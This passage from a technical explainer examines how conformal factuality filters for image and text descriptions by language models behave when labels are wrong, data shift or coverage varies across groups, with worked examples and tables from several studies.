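In tests on biographies and mathematical problems, they report the same statistical guarantee as a claim filter but more useful output, with the clearest gains where claims depend strongly on each other. Removing one step from a mathematical proof destroys its value, but removing a claim from an image description does less harm, because a reader can understand that a bench is wooden without knowing about the tree behind it.

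They didn't test images, so any benefit for vision-language models is speculative. GPT-4o-mini seems promising, since half of its descriptions contain no false claim before filtering. If repeated samples for the same photograph contain different errors, a good score could select a complete, correct description where a claim filter would delete most of the text. For LLaVA-1.5, only about one description in eight is free of errors, and for some images every sample may contain a mistake. The system could then only refuse or accept a flawed response. Resampling also takes more computation, because the model must write several descriptions and a scorer must check the claims in each one.

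## What happens when labels are wrong or new data differ

Coverage of 90% means that the labels count 90% of filtered responses as acceptable, on data like the calibration data. If the labeller overlooks false claims, true coverage can be far below 90% while every test that uses the same labels still gives 90%. Coverage can also fall when the images, the prompt or the model change after calibration. Even with correct labels and unchanged data, coverage can be too low for one kind of image while the average is still 90%.

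### How closely automatic labels match human judgement

To check GPT-4o's labels, Li and colleagues asked two people to independently label the claims from 50 photographs. The intraclass correlation coefficient between GPT-4o and the two people was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.87). This coefficient is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items rather than disagreement between raters. Values above 0.75 are conventionally considered good. The coefficient between GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was 0.81.

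Li and colleagues report 1,182 claims for this check, but that figure may count ratings, with one each from GPT-4o and the two people for every claim. The number of separate claims could then be only 394, a third of 1,182. I suggest this because 394 claims for 50 images is 7.88 per image, the same average as in their test on 100 images.

A developer can't tell from a correlation of 0.85 how many false claims GPT-4o missed. The check also covered only photographs described by LLaVA-1.5, so it provides no evidence about the labels for X-rays or invoices. Errors by stronger models may be subtler and harder to label.

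Some leniency in the labels is deliberate. Under the labelling instructions for photographs, GPT-4o should flag a wrong attribute only if it is critical to understanding the claim, and a wrong position only if it significantly changes the scene. It therefore normally accepts a claim that confuses "above the water" with "in the water". For photographs, 90% coverage means that 90% of responses contain no errors GPT-4o labels as material.

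Atabuzzaman and colleagues reused these labels for photographs but had GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, label claims about invoices and about birds, cars and dogs. One person then reviewed 372 of its labels on 50 images and agreed with 86.0% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two raters who label at random but use "true" and "false" as often as the real ones did. Kappa was 0.71, which by a common convention is substantial agreement.

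These figures weakly suggest that GPT-5.4's labels were more often too strict than too lenient. GPT-5.4 labelled 202 of the claims true and 170 false, and the person disagreed with 52 labels. If the disagreements went equally in both directions, kappa would be 0.718, which rounds to 0.72. Kappa rounds to 0.71 only if the person accepted at least 39 of the claims that GPT-5.4 rejected and rejected at most 13 of those it accepted. But this inference depends on kappa's third decimal place and on a single reviewer.

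Evidence from text is similar. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgement on 40 claims. The labels had an F1 score of 0.898, and in most disagreements GPT-4o had labelled a correct claim as incorrect.

### Findings that the physician left out

For X-rays, GPT-4o checks each claim against the physician's report, so the label depends on what the physician chose to write down. The instructions by Li and colleagues include the example of a claim that there are signs of pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. If the report doesn't mention an effusion, GPT-4o has to label the claim false, even if the claim seems plausible.

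Suppose an X-ray shows an old, healed rib fracture that the physician didn't mention because it was unrelated to the patient's cough. A model that reports the fracture is right, but the claim adds 1 to the loss. At zero tolerance, the response is acceptable only at thresholds that delete this claim. Each such case in the calibration set can raise the threshold and make the filter delete more true findings from other reports.

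A tolerance of 1 allows one finding per report that the physician didn't mention, even an invented one if it sounds plausible. The physician can also be wrong. A claim that repeats the mistake then counts as true, and a correct claim that contradicts it adds 3 to the loss. The promise for X-rays is therefore about agreement with a written report, not accuracy about the patient.

### Random labelling errors

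Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested the effect of random errors on their own filter, which limits the average share of false claims. They flipped a fixed percentage of the calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5's photograph descriptions, recalibrated the threshold for verification probability and measured the result on test responses with their original labels. The results are averages over 20 random draws:

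| Labels flipped | Threshold | Average share of false claims | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 0.054 | 25.0% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 0.012 | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.001 | 67.8% |
| 15% | 0.964 | below 0.001 | 77.1% |

Worse labels made the remaining text more accurate, because they made the filter stricter. Claims above a high threshold are mostly true, so most flips among them turn a true label into a false one. If a share $f$ of the claims kept in a response is false and each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected share labelled false is

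$$f(1-\varepsilon) + (1-f)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)f.$$

This is at least $\varepsilon$, even if every claim is true. The filter accepts a threshold only if the average share on the calibration set is at most about 0.046, counting empty responses as 0. With 10% of labels flipped, the non-empty responses average at least 0.10, so at least about 54% of responses must be empty to bring the overall average down to 0.046. With 15% flipped, at least about 69% must be empty. The measured abstention rates are higher than these minimums, and too few of the surviving claims in the test set are false to explain the difference.

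Random flips therefore make the filter remove more text, but coverage still meets the promised level. The original labels come from GPT-4o, so even the 0% row contains some errors, and the experiment measures the effect of adding more.

Real labelling errors also seem to behave differently from random flips. For Phi-3.5-vision's descriptions of birds, cars and dogs, the filter left 8% of responses empty, and the average share of false claims on the test set was 0.059. If 14% of the labels were wrong at random, the rate at which the human reviewer disagreed with GPT-5.4, that share should have been at least 0.92 × 0.14, or about 0.13. Either labelling errors are less common than the disagreements suggest, or they mostly affect claims the filter removes.

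### Errors that the labeller overlooks

The outcome is worse if the labeller makes mistakes in one direction and accepts false claims. Suppose that, in the earlier example with nine calibration responses, a target of 80% and zero tolerance, the labeller never notices a wrong colour, and the highest-scoring false claim in each of responses G, H and I is about a colour. Response G, the description of the dog, calls a green bicycle red. The labeller misses this error, so G's response threshold drops from 0.74 to 0.35, the score of the invented man. H has no other false claim, and the next false claim in I scores 0.52.

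| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response threshold, correct labels | −∞ | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Response threshold, colours overlooked | −∞ | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.35 | −∞ | 0.52 |

The calibrated threshold, the eighth smallest value in the row, falls from 0.81 to 0.55. At 0.55, eight of the nine responses are acceptable according to the faulty labels, but only five, A to E, actually are. The reader of G, for example, still sees a red bicycle. The three wrong labels have reduced coverage on these nine responses from eight to five.

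A repeated-split test can't find this failure if the same labeller provides the test labels, because the labeller misses the same colours in those too. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that systematic bias in the labels could make the threshold too permissive.

The size of the damage depends on $\eta$, the share of filtered responses that the labels count as acceptable although they contain an overlooked error beyond the tolerance:

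$$\text{true coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \eta.$$

Even a small error rate per claim can produce a large $\eta$ if the filter keeps a lot of text. Suppose 2% of the surviving claims are overlooked errors, independently of each other. A response with one claim then has a 2% chance of containing such an error, but a response with ten claims has a chance of $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. After ConfLVLM filters LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, the ones that aren't empty contain only one or two claims, which limits the problem. With a better confidence score, the filter would keep more claims, and the promised coverage would depend more on the quality of the labels.

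A developer can estimate $\eta$ by asking people to check a sample of filtered responses that the automatic labels count as acceptable. Agreement rates over all claims don't measure it. If 9 out of 300 sampled responses contain an overlooked error, $\eta$ is about 3%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Raising the target from 90% to about 93% or 94% would roughly compensate.

### Errors added by merging

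Merging the kept claims into prose can introduce errors that aren't counted in the measured coverage, because Li and colleagues calculate coverage from the labels of the separate claims. For most models they tested, they merge the claims using the language model within the same vision-language model that generated the flawed description. They use GPT-4o-mini instead for specialised models that can't follow the merging instruction, such as MAIRA-2.

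The merging model can make a mistake without inventing an object. Suppose the filter keeps two true claims, that a man is standing in the kitchen and that a person is holding a knife. If the person with the knife is a woman at the table, the merged sentence "A man is standing in the kitchen, holding a knife" is false, although it reuses the original words almost exactly. Splitting a description into self-contained claims removes the links between them, and the merging model has to guess those links because it receives only the claims in this step.

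Li and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Empty responses have nothing to merge, so the more of them there are, the less merging can affect coverage. At a 90% target, roughly a third of LLaVA-1.5 responses are non-empty and free of errors when CLIP provides the scores. If merging introduced errors into 5% of these (an invented figure), coverage would fall by less than two percentage points. With IntroConformal's verification probability as the score, about two thirds of responses are non-empty and free of errors, so the same 5% rate would lower coverage by more than three points.

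### Tests with changed data, on text

Calibration relies on exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds if new responses come from a different source than the labelled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* measures the effect of such a change in text-only systems.

One experiment changed the source of the calibration data. The test responses came from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and covered biographies, competition mathematics and search queries. The researchers calibrated the filter on 50 prompts answered by the same model or on 50 human-annotated examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of filtered answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was large for mathematics. The filter stayed on target with some scores from small models that check whether a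 document supports a claim, but it deleted many more true claims. With these same scores, it no longer stayed on target when the researchers replaced Qwen3-4B with a Llama or SmolLM2 model.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model. People labelled the GPT-4 examples, while GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the test answers, so the standard for a false claim may have changed too. With only 50 calibration responses, a threshold's true coverage also varies by about four percentage points at a 90% target, even when nothing has changed. Chance could therefore explain a small shortfall, but a large one like that in mathematics is harder to attribute to it.

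Another experiment replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones written by GPT-5-nano. The researchers kept a false claim only if the model, when prompted, classified it as something it might have produced, and otherwise generated another. Factuality fell sharply as the proportion of replaced claims rose. It partly recovered at very high targets, but there the filter also deleted most of the true claims.

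A moderate number of planted claims can greatly reduce coverage because a filtered answer fails if it keeps even one. Suppose the score can't tell planted claims from true ones, and a filtered answer keeps five claims. If a tenth of the true claims have been replaced, the chance that none of the five is planted is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so an original coverage of 90% would fall to about 53%. If a quarter have been replaced, coverage would fall to about 21%.

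The researchers then planted claims in the calibration data too. With 25% planted in the test answers, calibrating on data with 10% planted left factuality far below the target. Calibrating on data with 25% or 50% planted raised factuality again, but left many more answers empty. The score still couldn't separate planted claims from true ones, so removing the planted claims required a stricter threshold for all claims.

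Planted claims chosen to be convincing are a severe test, and ordinary changes in a system may do less damage. In either case, though, the remedy works only if the developer knows roughly how many errors of each kind to expect. If the developer underestimates them, the promised coverage no longer holds.

### Changed images, prompts and models

These results come from text, and filters for image descriptions may respond differently. The experiments by Li and colleagues and Atabuzzaman and colleagues don't test this, because each filter's calibration and test responses come from the same image collection, prompt and model. Still, the filters' structure makes some failures predictable.

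A new prompt can lower coverage even if the model remains just as accurate. Suppose that each description contains three false claims, and that each independently has the same chance of scoring above the threshold. The filter reaches 90% coverage if this chance is about 3.5%, since $0.965^3 \approx 0.90$. If the developer then asks for more detail and the model writes twice as much, with six false claims per description, coverage falls to $0.90^2$, or 81%, even though the model's rate of false claims and the quality of the score haven't changed. A limit on the share of false claims would be less sensitive to this change, because the number of true claims also doubles.

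Replacing the model changes both the errors and the scores. To reach 70% coverage with CLIP at zero tolerance, ConfLVLM must delete about half of GPT-4o-mini's claims but about three quarters of LLaVA-1.5's. A threshold calibrated on the better model could therefore be much too low for the worse one. If the confidence score comes from the model itself, an update can also shift the whole scale. Atabuzzaman and colleagues say their filter must be recalibrated after any fine-tuning or version change, including changes companies make to models offered online. They also warn that someone could craft an input that biases the model's yes-or-no answers, which would invalidate the bound.

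Li and colleagues suggest dealing with gradual change by replacing the calibration set from time to time or giving older examples less weight. For images of an entirely different kind, they recommend a separate detector that recognises unfamiliar input before it reaches the filter. They didn't test any of these measures.

Another method, proposed by Tibshirani and colleagues, gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. It suits a change in the mix of images if the labelled set contains enough of each kind and the relation between image, claims and errors stays the same. A new model version changes that relation, so it requires new labels.

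### When the average hides a weak group

Suppose that 80% of a user's photographs show simple scenes and 20% show crowded ones, and that one threshold gives 95% coverage on the simple scenes and 70% on the crowded ones. Average coverage is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%.$$

Someone who photographs only markets and railway stations has 70% coverage, not 90%. If crowded scenes grow to half of all photographs, average coverage falls to 82.5%, although coverage within each group hasn't changed.

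Calibrating a separate threshold for each group solves both problems. If coverage is 90% in each group, it is 90% for every mix of the two. But each threshold is then based on fewer labels. Of 400 calibration photographs, only 80 would show crowded scenes, so the true coverage of the crowded-scene threshold would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a single threshold calibrated on all 400. The developer also has to know in advance which groups matter and be able to assign every new image to one.

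The method of Cherian, Gibbs and Candès also uses groups fixed in advance, but it calibrates the threshold over all of them together and adjusts the claim scores to suit the task. Rubashevskii and colleagues say it relies on hand-crafted features and must solve a system of linear equations to find the threshold. They propose a method that learns the differences between prompts from data and needs no groups.

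### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

Rubashevskii and colleagues score the uncertainty of claims, so their filter keeps claims whose score is low. For each labelled response, let $V$ be the lowest uncertainty of any false claim. A threshold is safe for that response if it lies below $V$. The method has these steps:

1. Convert each prompt into a list of 32 numbers that represents its meaning.
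2. On one part of the labelled data, train a small neural network to predict from these numbers a value $g(x)$ that $V$ should exceed in 80% of similar cases, if the target is 80%. The training penalises a prediction above $V$ four times as heavily as one equally far below it.
3. On another part of the data, calculate $V/g(x)$ for every response and calibrate a single cut-off $\hat q$ for these ratios in the usual way.
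4. For a new prompt, keep the claims whose uncertainty is at most $\hat q \, g(x)$.

For example, suppose $\hat q$ is 1.1, and $g(x)$ is 0.6 for a question about an invention and 0.3 for one about a landmark. The thresholds are then 0.66 and 0.33, so the filter would keep a claim with uncertainty 0.5 in the answer about the invention but delete one in the answer about the landmark.

The average guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly. The network's training data are separate from the data for the third step, so $g$ is fixed before calibration starts. Dividing by $g$ only produces another score, and the counting argument works with any score. How well the network predicts affects only how evenly coverage is spread. No guarantee covers an individual prompt or category.

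In the experiments, language models wrote 300 answers in each of eight categories, which gives 2,400 labelled answers. Rubashevskii and colleagues used 30% of them to train the network, 40% to calibrate and 30% to test, and repeated this with 100 random splits. At a target of 80%, average coverage in each category was:

| Category | Mistral 7B, one threshold | Mistral 7B, adaptive | Gemma 3 12B, one threshold | Gemma 3 12B, adaptive |
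|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Biographies | 81.4% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 79.8% |
| Artworks | 75.5% | 81.1% | 65.1% | 81.2% |
| Books | 84.3% | 80.9% | 86.1% | 81.0% |
| Cities | 79.3% | 79.9% | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| Movies | 83.6% | 79.1% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Events | 78.0% | 81.5% | 74.0% | 77.7% |

With a single threshold for all answers, more than a third of Gemma's filtered answers about artworks contained a false claim, although the user had asked for at most a fifth. The adaptive threshold corrected this without using the category as an input. On Mistral's answers, it spread coverage more evenly than the single threshold in all 18 variations of the method, which changed the network size, the prompt representation or the data split.

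The next table compares four methods by how many percentage points coverage in each category deviates from 80% and by the share of claims they remove. Both figures are averages over the eight categories.

| Method | Needs categories | Deviation, Mistral | Deviation, Gemma | Claims removed, Mistral | Claims removed, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | no | 3.60 | 6.45 | 84% | 83% |
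| Adaptive | no | 0.87 | 0.85 | 84% | 82% |
| Cherian and colleagues | yes | 1.63 | 2.12 | 86% | 89% |
| Separate threshold per category | yes | 0.33 | 0.50 | 84% | 82% |

The deviation penalizes coverage above the target as much as coverage below it, so the method of Cherian and colleagues scores poorly even though its average coverage was above 80% in all 16 combinations of model and category. The adaptive method fell below 80% in seven of them, though usually by less than one percentage point. A user who needs at least 80% in every category might prefer the stricter method, even though it deletes more claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues attribute its strictness to the requirement to reach the target in every group with limited data.

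The adaptive method spreads coverage more evenly, but it moves deletions from one category to another without reducing them much. The share of claims removed from Gemma's answers rose from 81% to 89% for artworks and fell from 88% to 83% for inventions. Because the confidence score is weak, both the single and the adaptive threshold deleted more than 80% of the correct claims overall to reach a coverage target of 80%.

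The adaptive method's results also vary more between splits. The standard deviation of coverage within a category was mostly between 5 and 6 points, compared with 3 to 5 points for a single threshold. Measurement noise explains part of this, because each test set contains only about 90 answers per category. The adaptive method also has less data for calibration and adds the uncertainty of a trained network. A developer who calibrates once could get coverage well below the target in some category.

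The method distinguishes easy from difficult cases by the prompt, but in the photograph tests by Li and colleagues every prompt is the same request for a detailed description. The network would therefore return the same value for every photograph, and the filter would again use a single threshold. To work on image descriptions, the method would have to use features of the image instead, for example from CLIP, and those features would have to reflect what makes an image difficult. The small number of labels is another obstacle. Li and colleagues had only 500 labelled responses per model for each task, about a fifth of the number in the text experiments.
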